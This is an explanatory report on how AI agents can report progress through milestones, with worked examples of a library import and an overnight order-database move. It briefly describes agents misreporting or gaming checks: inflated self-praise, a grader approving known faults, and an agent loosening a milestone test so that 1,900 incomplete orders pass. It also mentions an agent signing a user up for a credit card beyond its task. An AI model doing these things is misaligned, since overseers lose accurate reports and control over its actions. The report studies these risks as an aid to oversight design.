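# Reporting an AI agent's progress by milestones instead of full transcripts

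## What a long agent run produces and why people get reports instead

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a folder of files. A run starts when a person writes a request and ends when the agent sends its final message. Some runs take a minute, while others go on through the night as the person who started them sleeps or does something else.

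Few people have time to read the full record of a long agent run, so many products send short reports of what the agent has achieved and keep the full record in the background. These reports are often organised around milestones, which are results that change what a person knows or has to decide. A milestone can be named in advance or recognised during the run. "The payment page works in all three browsers" is a milestone, while "opened the payment file" is a step. A milestone report is a short message about which milestone the agent reached or missed, and the evidence for that. People who rely on these reports have much less to read, but they don't see most of the work directly. How much they lose depends on what the reports include, when they arrive, and how easily a reader can get from a report to the record behind it.

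### The three records of a run

During a run, the model issues a tool call, which is a single action such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button. Ordinary software executes the action and returns the result as text or an image. The model receives the result, issues the next call, and continues this way until it produces a message without a call.

An agent run typically leaves three records: a plan the agent writes before it starts, a full log (also called the transcript or trace) of every message, tool call and result in order, and a final message in which the agent describes what it did. The plan covers only what the agent intended to do. The final message is a self-report, and researchers have measured gaps in such reports. The log is the most complete of the three because software records each call and result as it happens, whatever the agent later claims, but its length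 is a drawback.

A single overnight run can leave dozens of transcripts and logs. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the app developer Blahunka (2026) describes a 14.6-hour session in which coding agents built 11 features for a note-taking app, one after another. A manager agent, which wrote no code, started a fresh agent for each feature and approved its plan. That agent built the feature, then had to use automated tests and a screen recording of the app in a simulator to prove that it worked. Two AI reviewers checked the change, the building agent fixed what they found, and the manager merged the result. By morning there were 11 transcripts from the building agents, 11 reviews from one reviewer and 11 logs from the other, plus the manager's own session and the history of code changes. When Blahunka wanted to know where the time had gone, another agent went through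 these records and assigned every second to a category, with an expected error of about 10%, and found that the model had been working for only 26% of the night.

The tests and screen recordings in that account are artifacts, which are things an agent produces that a person can inspect directly. Charts, code changes and plans are other examples. Readers can use an artifact to check a claim in the final message without opening the log.

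### How much there is to read

For *Atlas*, a paper about a workspace for reviewing long runs, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. Their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. After each run, participants spent between half an hour and more than two hours on what the paper calls sensemaking, which means finding out what the agent had produced, which choices lay behind it and whether those choices served the purpose.

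The participant with the shortest runs, 5 to 30 minutes, needed 30 minutes to an hour to make sense of them, so reviewing the work took longer than the run itself. The two participants whose runs could exceed 19 hours estimated their review time at two hours or more. If those estimates are roughly right, review time grows much more slowly than run length, and people review each hour of a long run less closely than each hour of a short one. The figures are self-reported and come from a dozen heavy users, all in research, so they are useful only for orders of magnitude. All 12 said that the volume of output often or always overwhelmed them.

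A much larger body of data comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's own workforce and found that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. They estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. That figure covers a wide spread. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, goes through the study's breakdown by department:

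| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | more hours than a week contains |

The study estimates the hours in the table by counting the tokens (word fragments) that the model writes in interactive sessions, converting them at 0.75 words per token, and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that rate, the engineers' 424 hours correspond to about 6.4 million words a week. People read program code more slowly than that, so the true figure for engineers may well be higher. The count also covers only what the model wrote, while a full log includes the files and test results that the tools returned.

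Agents wait for people because they produce so much output and have so few readers. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the study, says that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean summary of the full document, specifies that the figure applies to interactive sessions, in which an employee and an agent go back and forth, so it is weak evidence about unattended runs such as Blahunka's, where another agent approved the plans.

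Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents and by monitoring agent pipelines. This "meta-work", as the study calls it, rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. PyTorchKR explains that an automatic classifier estimated these shares from 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they are approximate. It also points out that this is an AI company's study of itself, with no raw data for outsiders to check. Anthropic is an extreme case of agent use, and its numbers are best read as showing what happens when agents become very cheap to start.

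Besides producing a lot of output, agents can make minor requests sound as urgent as serious ones. One Anthropic engineer, whom Hochstein quotes from the study, compared them to children who announce "I need my juice box opened" with the same alarm as a child with a bleeding finger. A person running several agents has to read each request to find out whether it matters.

### The formats on one small example

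Suppose a librarian asks an agent to move 3,000 member records from an old spreadsheet into a new membership system, merge any duplicates, and then email a welcome message to everyone. The job takes two hours. The librarian could follow it in any of these ways:

| Format | What the librarian sees | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Live stream of actions | "Opened members file. Read rows 1 to 500. Searched for matching surnames…" | Every tool call, as it happens; useful only to someone who is watching |
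| Progress indicator | A bar at 60%, "1,800 of 3,000 rows" | Pace, with no information about quality |
| Notification | A buzz on the phone at lunch | Seeks attention from someone who is busy elsewhere |
| Milestone report | "Import complete: 2,860 members, after merging 140 duplicates. List of merged pairs attached." | One result, with evidence |
| Checkpoint | "Ready to email 2,860 people. Send, edit or cancel?" | The agent stops until the librarian decides |
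| Final summary | A closing message about the import, the merging and the email | Covers the whole run, after the fact |
| Artifact | The list of merged pairs; the draft email | A thing to inspect, where the other formats describe |

These formats overlap because their names describe different properties. "Notification" describes how a message is delivered, and a notification can carry a milestone report or a checkpoint question. "Checkpoint" describes control over the work, which halts when the agent reaches one. A milestone report can also sit on a page until someone looks at it, with no notification sent.

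Suppose two members are a father and son with the same name and address, and the agent merged them. The progress bar still reaches 100%, the totals still add up, and the final summary describes a successful import. This is a silent defect, a mistake that causes no visible failure, so the work looks finished. The live stream showed the merge as one line among thousands. The list of merged pairs also includes it, and is short enough that the librarian might spot it. Of the seven formats, the artifact gives the best chance of catching the error, but only if somebody opens it.

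### Supervising work that nobody watched

People had this problem with machines long before language models. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, calls it supervisory control when an automatic system does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets the goals, monitors it and steps in when necessary. Pilots on autopilot and operators in power-station control rooms work this way. Hochstein takes the central lesson from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed around such control rooms in the early 1980s: new automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it.

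Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the same thinking to agents in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They write that as people delegate longer tasks, they stop making individual decisions and start overseeing a process that makes them, while remaining responsible for whether the choices serve their goals. That role calls for situation awareness, a concept from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three parts: noticing what happened, understanding what it means, and anticipating what may follow. In the library, the librarian has to notice that the agent merged 140 pairs of records, understand that each merge combines two borrowing histories, and anticipate, before the email goes out, that a wrongly merged member will not get one. A report can serve the first part well and fail at the others. "140 duplicates merged" is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that borrowing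 histories were combined too.

Decaying situation awareness leads to what human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who only monitors an automatic system gradually loses track of its state and gets out of practice, and so copes badly when the system fails and somebody has to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the rare, difficult cases. The parallel with agents is imperfect, because a train driver may have seconds to react, whereas someone reading about a finished run can usually take an afternoon. But the loss of understanding does carry over, since a person who did not see the choices being made has to reconstruct them before judging them.

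Participants in the interviews behind Atlas described agent errors that were easy to miss. One discovered by accident that the agent had fixed the sample size of an experiment at 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single incorrect if-statement had invalidated an entire experiment, and caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A less experienced reader would probably have accepted it. A third had checked that the agent followed the agreed plan, and it had, but the error was in implementation details that the plan didn't cover.

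Readers must attend to each detail in a report, and the sums above suggest they already have more than they can read, but any detail left out may hide a mistake. Asking the agent for a shorter account doesn't solve this. Suh and colleagues explain that summaries and follow-up questions work when people know what they want to find out, but after a long run they often don't know which decision to ask about. Hiding too much can also make people delegate less. Every participant in the interviews delegated more when the agent's decisions were visible and seemed sensible, and pulled back when they were not.

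### What a person needs to know, and when

A report cannot contain everything, so it helps to have a list of what it must not omit. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve challenges, five of which concern information the agent has to give the person. The researchers, from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, drew the list from earlier research and their own experience of building agents, and illustrated it largely with invented scenarios, so it works better as a checklist than as a finding.

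Before the work begins, people need to know what the agent can do and what it is about to do. An agent's abilities can be hard to judge. In one real case from the paper, ChatGPT was charting a public dataset about leaves and used simulated data because its command line had no internet access, even though the same product could browse the web by other means. Someone who only glanced at the chart could have thought it showed the real data. Knowing what the agent will do next matters most before expensive or irreversible actions, such as deleting old files that turn out to include project documents, so people need this information again whenever such an action approaches during the run.

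While an agent is working, the person overseeing it needs to know what it is doing now so they can decide whether to intervene. An agent buying office supplies may follow a good plan and then find that the cheapest shop can't deliver until next month. The person can still change the plan at that point if they know about the delay.

After a run, the user still has to find out whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it changed anything else. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs its user up for a new credit card, because the card made the flight cheaper. A report organised around the goal would correctly say that the flight is booked, but it might never mention the credit card. Checking whether the agent achieved the goal can also take effort. A 100-page literature survey may look complete and still contain invented references, and the reader can't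 quickly tell whether the agent searched all the relevant sources. To help with this, Bansal and colleagues suggest an overview from which the reader can drill down into the details of what the agent did.

Three of the remaining challenges concern what a person must convey to the agent, namely goals, preferences and feedback. The last four apply to all communication between the two. They include helping people verify the agent's behaviour and choosing the right level of detail, two aims that conflict. In one scenario, an agent manages a company's social media accounts and, to be transparent, sends the user an update about every draft, schedule change and trend. One update says that it has moved a post to a new date. The user overlooks it among dozens of others, and the post coincides with a sensitive industry event and causes a backlash.

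Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents say little about steps the user already expects and raise surprising ones early, when the user can still inspect or change them. The rule is sensible, but an agent can follow it only if it has some idea of what this particular user expects. Hochstein doubts that current agents do, and cites a paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and others on making automation a "team player". More than twenty years ago, that paper listed modelling the beliefs of human partners among its ten challenges. When an agent lacks such a model, the user has to tell it what they expect, most naturally before the run starts.

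## Choosing the milestones before the run

Before an agent starts, many experienced users already try to decide when it should report to them. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do this. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution who used AI tools heavily. Each participant picked a project that would take a few months, such as a literature review or a note-taking app. They spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, and were then interviewed.

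The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. The colleague got what the researchers call a compass, meaning a goal, some reasons to care about it, and freedom to choose how to reach it. The AI got output templates, lists of approved sources and rules about when to stop. Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and, as one designer put it, to "steamroll right ahead" when it should have asked.

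About half of the participants wrote check-in rules into the AI's brief. The designer asked for a daily message about what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and told it to get in touch at once if it was uncertain. An engineer wanted a progress document with new findings, prototypes and screen recordings every 24 hours. A researcher planning a literature review told the AI not to search until she had approved the search criteria. Her rule is the most useful to a busy reader because the AI writes when it has a result that needs a decision, whereas a daily message arrives even if nothing has happened.

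Petridis and colleagues propose that the agent and the user agree on check-in criteria before the work begins. The agent would suggest likely milestones and ambiguities, and the user would choose which should prompt a message. In a literature review, a finished outline is a milestone. An ambiguity might be whether to include highly relevant papers that no journal has published yet, if the brief doesn't cover them. While it waits for an answer, the agent could sketch the review with and without those papers so the user can compare. The researchers also suggest a test run, a miniature version of the whole task that exposes obstacles nobody thought of when writing the brief.

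The researchers present these ideas as hypotheses and have not built or tested any of them. Their participants wrote briefs without running them, so the study shows what experienced users expect of agents, but not whether their rules would have worked. They also had older models in mind (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5). According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), the latest models are more reliable at knowing when to check in, though the article gives no figures. Agents with better judgement should need fewer rules, but users still have to say what they need to know.

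### Four tests for a milestone

One participant's brief included the milestone "Conduct a literature review on published AD [audio description] research". This names a task, so someone who hears that it is done still doesn't know what the review covered or what to do next. A useful milestone passes four tests: somebody can check whether it was met, the answer changes a decision, it comes before something hard to undo, and a miss is as easy to recognise as a success.

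An invented example shows how the tests work. An online shop stops taking orders at 11 p.m. so that an agent can move its 120,000 past orders to a new database. The run takes six hours and 400 tool calls, while the shop's manager sleeps. Before the shop reopens at 8 a.m., the manager has to decide whether to run it on the new database or the old one. Nobody knows at the start that 1,900 of the orders will have no delivery address in the new database.

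| Activity update | Milestone for the same stage | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Analysing data" | "The restored copy matches the original on all record counts" | The backup restores with no records missing, so the move can begin |
| "Moving orders" | "All 120,000 order numbers appear exactly once in the new database" | The move lost no orders and duplicated none |
| "Checking for problems" | "Every order has all its required fields" | Whether the new database is fit to use |

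A milestone is checkable only if there is a definite answer to whether the agent has met it. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide for developers, recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". The user writes a list of such criteria, called a rubric, and a separate grader model scores the agent's output against each one. The grader works in its own context window (the text available to a model) so that the working agent's choices don't influence it. An engineer at Anthropic who set up agents to build whole apps found that they confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was little better before tuning, because it would identify a real fault and then approve the work anyway. A specific criterion such as "No duplicate order numbers" leaves the grader much less room to be lenient.

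Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, rubrics with a grader raised task success by up to 10 points. This result concerns the quality of the agent's work and doesn't show whether the people supervising the agent understood that work any better.

A milestone can be easy to check and still be useless for deciding anything. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), a guide to replacing old business software with the help of a coding agent, includes a sample progress list with ticked boxes for an inventory, a technical report, a design and a test plan. Anyone can confirm that these documents exist, but at that point the new program had no runnable entry point, and the tests meant to compare it with the old one contained placeholders. Someone deciding whether to retire the old system would learn almost nothing from the four ticks.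 The same guide provides the basis for a much better milestone, a validation document that defines, before the new code exists, what "matching outputs" means when both systems run on the same data. If the reader would act the same way whether or not an item was done, it belongs in the log rather than among the milestones.

The timing of a milestone matters because some actions limit the options that remain. Before the agent starts moving anything, the manager needs to know that the backup works. The manager also needs to hear about incomplete orders before the shop reopens, because after that new orders collect in the new database, and going back to the old one means moving those too.

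Misses need as much thought as successes, because if the agent reports only successes, silence at 4 a.m. could mean that it is still working, is stuck or has skipped the check. Anthropic's grader avoids this by returning a result after every evaluation. "Satisfied" ends the work, and "needs revision" sends the agent back for another attempt. Other results cover running out of attempts (three by default), a rubric that doesn't fit the task, and an interruption. The shop's manager could avoid the same problem by adding one sentence to the brief: "Report a miss after three failed attempts, or at 4 a.m., whichever comes first."

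A single milestone can cover many checks. In one of the Anthropic engineer's app builds, the agents agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making tool. A person following that run needs only one message with the overall result and any failed criteria.

### Why percentage bars fail

The librarian's progress bar in the earlier example counted rows in a spreadsheet of fixed length. A percentage needs a known total, and most agent runs don't have one. The tianpan.co blog post *Why You Can't Put a Progress Bar on an Agent* explains that an agent discovers its work as it goes. One file leads to three more, or a failed test leads to an unplanned repair, and step 4 of 7 becomes step 4 of 19. Usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's long-standing advice to show a percentage indicator for any wait of more than 10 seconds assumes that somebody can calculate the percentage. The post concludes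 that the figure is undefined until the work is over. If people could list every step in advance, they could write an ordinary script instead of using an agent.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in the number of tokens they used. It also describes a forecasting system trained on recorded runs. For one model on a set of software repair tasks, the system's average error was 144,000 tokens before the run started and 80,000 for the remaining work once the run was under way. The error fell partly because less work remained to be predicted, but the later forecasts also use evidence from completed steps. An estimate for an agent run should therefore be a range that the software updates during the run.

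Asking the agent how long a task will take doesn't help much. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high. Sol's median forecast was 15 minutes and its median run took 6, so a progress bar based on those figures would show 40% when the agent finished. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives a plausible reason, which is that a model observes tokens but not elapsed time.

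Giving the agent a fixed amount of time and letting the bar follow the clock doesn't help either. Astra was good at keeping to a requested duration, ending 63% of its runs within 5% of it. But in 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept, and the bar would have kept moving while it did.

Estimates of remaining work can still be useful when the work is repetitive or a mistake does little harm. *JS$^2$* (2026) describes a scheduling system for servers that run many agents. The system subtracts the steps an agent has completed from the steps in its plan, or uses similar past tasks if there is no plan. The estimate is accurate enough to order a queue, where a wrong guess just puts one task ahead of another. In the shop, "84,000 of 120,000 orders copied" is an accurate count for the copying stage, but it can't be used to estimate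 how long the checks and repairs afterwards will take.

The manager can see the whole run as a list of milestones, each marked as reached, missed or still open. "Three of six" shouldn't be reported as "50%", because the stages differ in length. The manager can also see the plan, with additions clearly marked. The tianpan.co post argues that users forgive a plan that visibly grows far more readily than a progress bar that jumps backwards. This is plausible, but the post offers no data.

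Elapsed time and tokens used are also reliable figures, which the post compares to an odometer. If similar jobs use about 200,000 tokens and this one has passed 800,000, something has probably gone wrong. Software should supply the elapsed time, because agents depend on timestamps to work it out. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other time cues from the records of finished runs, Sol's typical error in estimating how long the runs took rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38.

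### Milestones for the order database

Before the run, the manager and the agent agree on six milestones:

| Milestone | Evidence the report must include | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A restored copy of the old database matches the original on all record counts | Both sets of counts, table by table | Whether the move can begin |
| 2. In a trial move of 1,000 orders, old and new records match field by field | The comparison, with every difference | Whether to move the rest in the same way |
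| 3. All 120,000 order numbers appear exactly once in the new database | The numbers of missing and duplicate orders, and the query that counted them | Whether to repeat the copying |
| 4. Every order has all its required fields | The number of incomplete orders and a full list of them | Whether the new database is fit to use |
| 5. Order values add up to the same total for each month in both databases | The monthly totals side by side | Whether the accounts can rely on the new database |
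| 6. The shop's software can place, find and refund a test order on the new database | Test results and a screen recording | Whether the shop can reopen on the new database |

The agent reaches every milestone except the fourth. In 1,900 older orders, the old system kept the delivery address inside a free-text note, and after three attempts the agent can't extract it reliably. The other 118,100 orders are complete. The third milestone passes because an order without an address still has an order number, and the fifth passes because it still has a price. If the manager had asked only for counts and totals, the move would appear to have no errors.

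The trial move missed the problem because the agent used the 1,000 most recent orders. A random sample of that size would have contained about 16 faulty orders. The manager could have prevented the miss by specifying a random sample in the second milestone.

Some events deserve a report even though no milestone mentions them. The manager and the agent agree on these as well:

- The agent needs to change or delete something in the old database.
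- The brief doesn't settle a case, such as two customers who share an order number.
- More than 1,000 orders fail any one check.
- Copying takes more than twice as long as the trial move predicted.
- The agent has done something outside the task, such as emailing a customer.
- Somebody needs to add, drop or reword a milestone.

The 1,900 incomplete orders set off the third of these triggers as soon as the agent runs the check, before it has used up its three attempts. Whether that message should wake the manager is a separate question, since interruptions also have drawbacks.

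### When the plan changes

One objection to settling the list at 11 p.m. is that it depends on what the manager and the agent know then. Agents also often abandon steps they had planned, sometimes for good reasons. Petridis and colleagues warn that rigid briefs written up front may be especially brittle when requirements change or the work brings surprises. If the milestones were steps, such as "convert the customer table, then import the orders in batches of 5,000", much of the list could be out of date by midnight.

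Milestones should fix the outcomes and their tests but let the steps vary. "All 120,000 order numbers appear exactly once" works whether the agent copies the orders in one batch or in fifty. The Anthropic engineer took the same approach in the app builds. A planning agent expanded a short request into a full specification but left out detailed technical instructions, because an early mistake in them would have spread through the rest of the work. The building agent and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean for each stage before the builder wrote any code for it.

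With this arrangement, the agents produced a game-making app with a playable game in it, at more than 20 times the cost of an agent working alone from the same request. The lone agent's app had a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. This was a single comparison between setups that differed in several ways, so it can't show how much the agreements contributed.

The engineer later removed the stages for a stronger model and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the run. Better models may need fewer intermediate checks to do good work. But milestones also help the person make decisions. The manager would want proof that the backup worked before the move, however capable the agent was.

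Outcomes set before the run need careful wording. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that in the Goal mode of Codex, its coding agent, the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. A vague goal therefore gives the agent vague criteria for stopping. For long runs, OpenAI advises users to name one objective, one stopping condition and the commands or artifacts that prove progress.

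Sometimes an outcome or its test has to change as well. OpenAI's modernisation guide has the agent keep a plan file with sections for progress, surprises and decisions. *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, a forum user's partial reconstruction of OpenAI's planning template, includes a rule that every section of the plan must reflect any revision. Each revision to a milestone list should also produce a report with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change.

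Without a revision report, an agent can turn a miss into a success by changing the test. Suppose the shop's agent makes the delivery address an optional field. All 120,000 orders now pass, and in the morning the manager sees six milestones marked as reached. A revision report would read: "Milestone 4 changed at 3:40 a.m. Delivery address is now optional, because 1,900 older orders have it in a note. Under the original test, this milestone was missed." Under a stricter rule, which is safer still, the agent may add milestones or tighten their tests by itself, but only the manager may drop a milestone or loosen its test.

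## When to notify, when to wait and when to stop for an answer

At 2 a.m., while the manager is asleep, the agent moving the shop's orders finds that 1,900 of them have no delivery address. As with any event in a run, the agent can log it without telling anyone, add it to a batch of messages for the manager to read later, notify the manager at once, or stop at a checkpoint until the manager answers.

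| Choice | When it fits | Example from the order move |
|---|---|---|
| Record silently | Nobody would do anything differently | One block of orders failed to copy, then went through on the second try |
| Add to a batch | Somebody may want to act, but waiting costs little | Sixty customers have phone numbers in an outdated format |
| Notify at once | Waiting is costly, though the agent can carry on | Copying is so slow that the shop may not reopen at 8 a.m. |
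| Stop at a checkpoint | The next action is costly to get wrong and hard to undo | The agent needs to delete records from the old database |

Whether to notify, wait or stop for an answer depends on the stakes, on whether the agent's next action is reversible, and on whether the agent can continue without an answer. The stakes are what the person could lose if the agent chooses wrongly. Reversibility limits that loss. An agent that copies orders in the wrong format can copy them again, but it can't unsend an email to 2,860 library members. An irreversible action doesn't always need approval, though. Agents often delete temporary files, and a person asked to confirm each deletion would soon stop reading the questions.

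An agent can ask a question and keep working if the rest of the work doesn't depend on the answer. An agent that stops at 2 a.m. for a manager who gets up at 7 loses five hours, so it should do all the work it can before stopping at a checkpoint. It usually needs to send a notification when it stops, because otherwise the manager may not know it is waiting.

### Weighing a message against the interruption

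Researchers at Microsoft worked on a similar problem with email. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) proposed that software should alert people only when the benefit of telling them now outweighs the disruption.

The value of an alert depends on how quickly losses build up while a message goes unread and how much sooner the alert gets it read. People check their messages without prompting, and the paper calls the time between these checks the inspection interval. A manager who looks at the agent's page every ten minutes would gain at most ten minutes from an alert, however serious the news.

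The loss from an interruption depends on what the person is doing. Software can't know this for certain, so Horvitz and colleagues estimate the probability of each activity from evidence such as the calendar and recent typing, then average the losses, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the shop moves its orders on a public holiday instead, while the manager is in the office. There is a 70% chance that the manager is doing routine paperwork, when an interruption would lose 5 minutes, and a 30% chance that the manager is on a call with a supplier, when it would lose 15. The expected loss is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 minutes.

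For agent runs, the rule can take a simpler form. The agent should interrupt if

*p* × *s* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the person would change the agent's course, *s* is the cost that changing it now would save, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

The agent can't reliably extract the 1,900 addresses from the notes, so it plans to copy each whole note into the address field, including any gate codes and old complaints. Suppose this plan has a 30% chance of being the wrong choice, and correcting it afterwards would take 170 minutes of the manager's time. Asking now would save an expected 0.3 × 170 = 51 minutes, far more than the 8 minutes it takes, so the agent should send a notification.

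If the brief had said, "If you can't extract a field, copy the original text," the chance of the manager objecting would be perhaps 2%. The expected gain would fall to 3.4 minutes, less than the time the manager would lose to the interruption, so the agent would add the item to a batch instead of interrupting.

The break-even probability is 8 ÷ 170, or about 5%. The agent therefore only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below 5%. The result is more sensitive to the time lost to the interruption, which may be much more than 8 minutes. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If an interruption loses the user 60 minutes, even the 51-minute message should wait.

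An irreversible action with high stakes belongs at a checkpoint even when the agent is almost certainly right, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify an interruption. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the records the agent wants to delete are still needed, but rebuilding them would take 200 hours. Asking first would save an expected 120 minutes, which is 1% of 12,000 minutes.

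Waking the manager at 2 a.m. is worthwhile only if it sets them back less than 51 minutes, and a broken night could easily set them back more. A better option than guessing or waking anybody is for the agent to leave the address fields empty, keep the notes, mark the 1,900 orders and go on to check the monthly totals. Nothing then needs undoing, so an early answer saves much less time, and the question can go at the top of the 7 a.m. message. An agent can often avoid interrupting someone by making a reversible choice.

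Someone still has to supply the numbers. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) describe a working system, the Notification Platform, in which users could adjust the default costs of interruption with sliders. The system then put a dollar value on sending each message by each device and type of alert, allowing for the chance that the alert would never reach the person, and chose the best combination. The manager could do something similar before an agent run by listing the hours when only a serious problem justifies a call. The agent can better estimate how long a correction would take, since it did the work.

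### Several agents at once

The rule applies to one message at a time, so a person with several agents may still receive too many messages that pass it. Suppose six agents each send five notices an hour, and each notice takes two minutes to read and answer. Those 30 notices would take the full hour, leaving no time for other work. Returning to an interrupted task takes more time. If that brought the total to 8 minutes per notice, an hour's notices would take four hours.

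Notices also arrive irregularly. If four agents send questions at once to someone whose hour is already full, each agent that can't continue without an answer sits idle. A person who wants to keep half of every hour free can handle 15 two-minute notices in the other half, or two or three from each agent.

An agent that knows only about its own run can't apply such a limit sensibly. It may send its third notice of the hour about a phone number while another agent, which has used up its share, is about to delete something. One program should therefore collect the notices from all the agents, rank them and decide which to deliver. The manager agent in Blahunka's overnight session did part of this job by approving the other agents' plans itself. That removes interruptions altogether, but no person sees the decisions as they happen.

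### Batches

Several small messages can together justify an interruption when none would alone. Horvitz and colleagues extend their rule to batches by adding up the value of the messages and subtracting the disruption of a single, more complicated alert. Three items worth 3.4 minutes each are worth 10.2 minutes together. If reading all three takes the manager 9 minutes, the batch is worth sending, though no item alone would justify an 8-minute interruption. The sum overstates the batch's value if the messages overlap. Notices about missing streets, postcodes and countries may all concern the same 1,900 orders, in which case the manager learns little from the second and third.

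The best evidence on batching comes from a randomised trial of phone notifications. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) analysed data from 237 smartphone owners in India. After a week of normal use, an app delivered their notifications for two weeks in one of four ways: as usual, every hour on the hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Everyone could still check for messages by opening their other apps.

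People with three batches a day reported better concentration, less stress and higher productivity than those who received notifications as usual. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often. Most of the differences were medium-sized, around half a standard deviation. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. Those who received no notifications also felt less interrupted, but they were more anxious than people with normal notifications and didn't concentrate any better.

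Even the three-batch group worried more about missing something important. This worry matters because people who expect bad news go and look for it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* also cites a long-term study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. With agents, the person could agree in advance which events will always trigger an immediate notification. If the agent and the delivery system are working, a quiet phone then means that none of those events has occurred.

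The trial is only a limited guide to agent reports. Fitz and colleagues tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about 31% of participants dropped out or completed too few surveys. Phone notifications also differ from an agent's questions, which can halt its work until someone replies. Three batches a day could suit progress reports, but a question that keeps an agent idle from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. needs to reach someone sooner.

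### Natural breaks

A message can also wait until the person reaches a pause. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied bounded deferral, in which the software holds a message while the person is busy and delivers it as soon as they become free or a time limit runs out.

The limit can be short. Among 113 Microsoft employees, busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within a minute or two. The researchers matched two people's email from one working week against records of when each was busy. With a four-minute limit, alerts during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. The researchers calculated these reductions from existing logs, so the results don't show how either person would have felt about the delay. The employees also defined "busy" themselves, using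 rules about computer activity and nearby conversation, so a pause in typing may have counted as free time even if the person was still concentrating.

In experiments reported in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notices arrived at breakpoints in their task instead of immediately.

A more recent study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), followed 15 professional developers for five days as an AI assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions for improving their code. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, for example after they had declined an edit by the AI.

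Timing may explain only part of this difference. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a reason to ignore its next idea, and the suggestions differed between the two situations. The suggestions were also offers of help, which a developer can ignore with little risk, unlike a report that 1,900 orders are incomplete. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments, and holding a message for a few minutes does little harm in a run that lasts for hours.

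The time limit should depend on what the agent is doing. A message that it has reached a milestone can wait until lunch. If the agent has stopped and needs an answer, a limit of a few minutes makes more sense. An agent that has emailed customers by mistake should report it immediately.

### Updates during a run of less than a minute

In a very short run, the person usually waits for the result, so there may be no other work to interrupt. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant should keep talking during such a run or stay quiet until it finishes. They put each of 45 people from a car company in the driving seat of a stationary, full-size vehicle mock-up with a voice assistant and a central screen.

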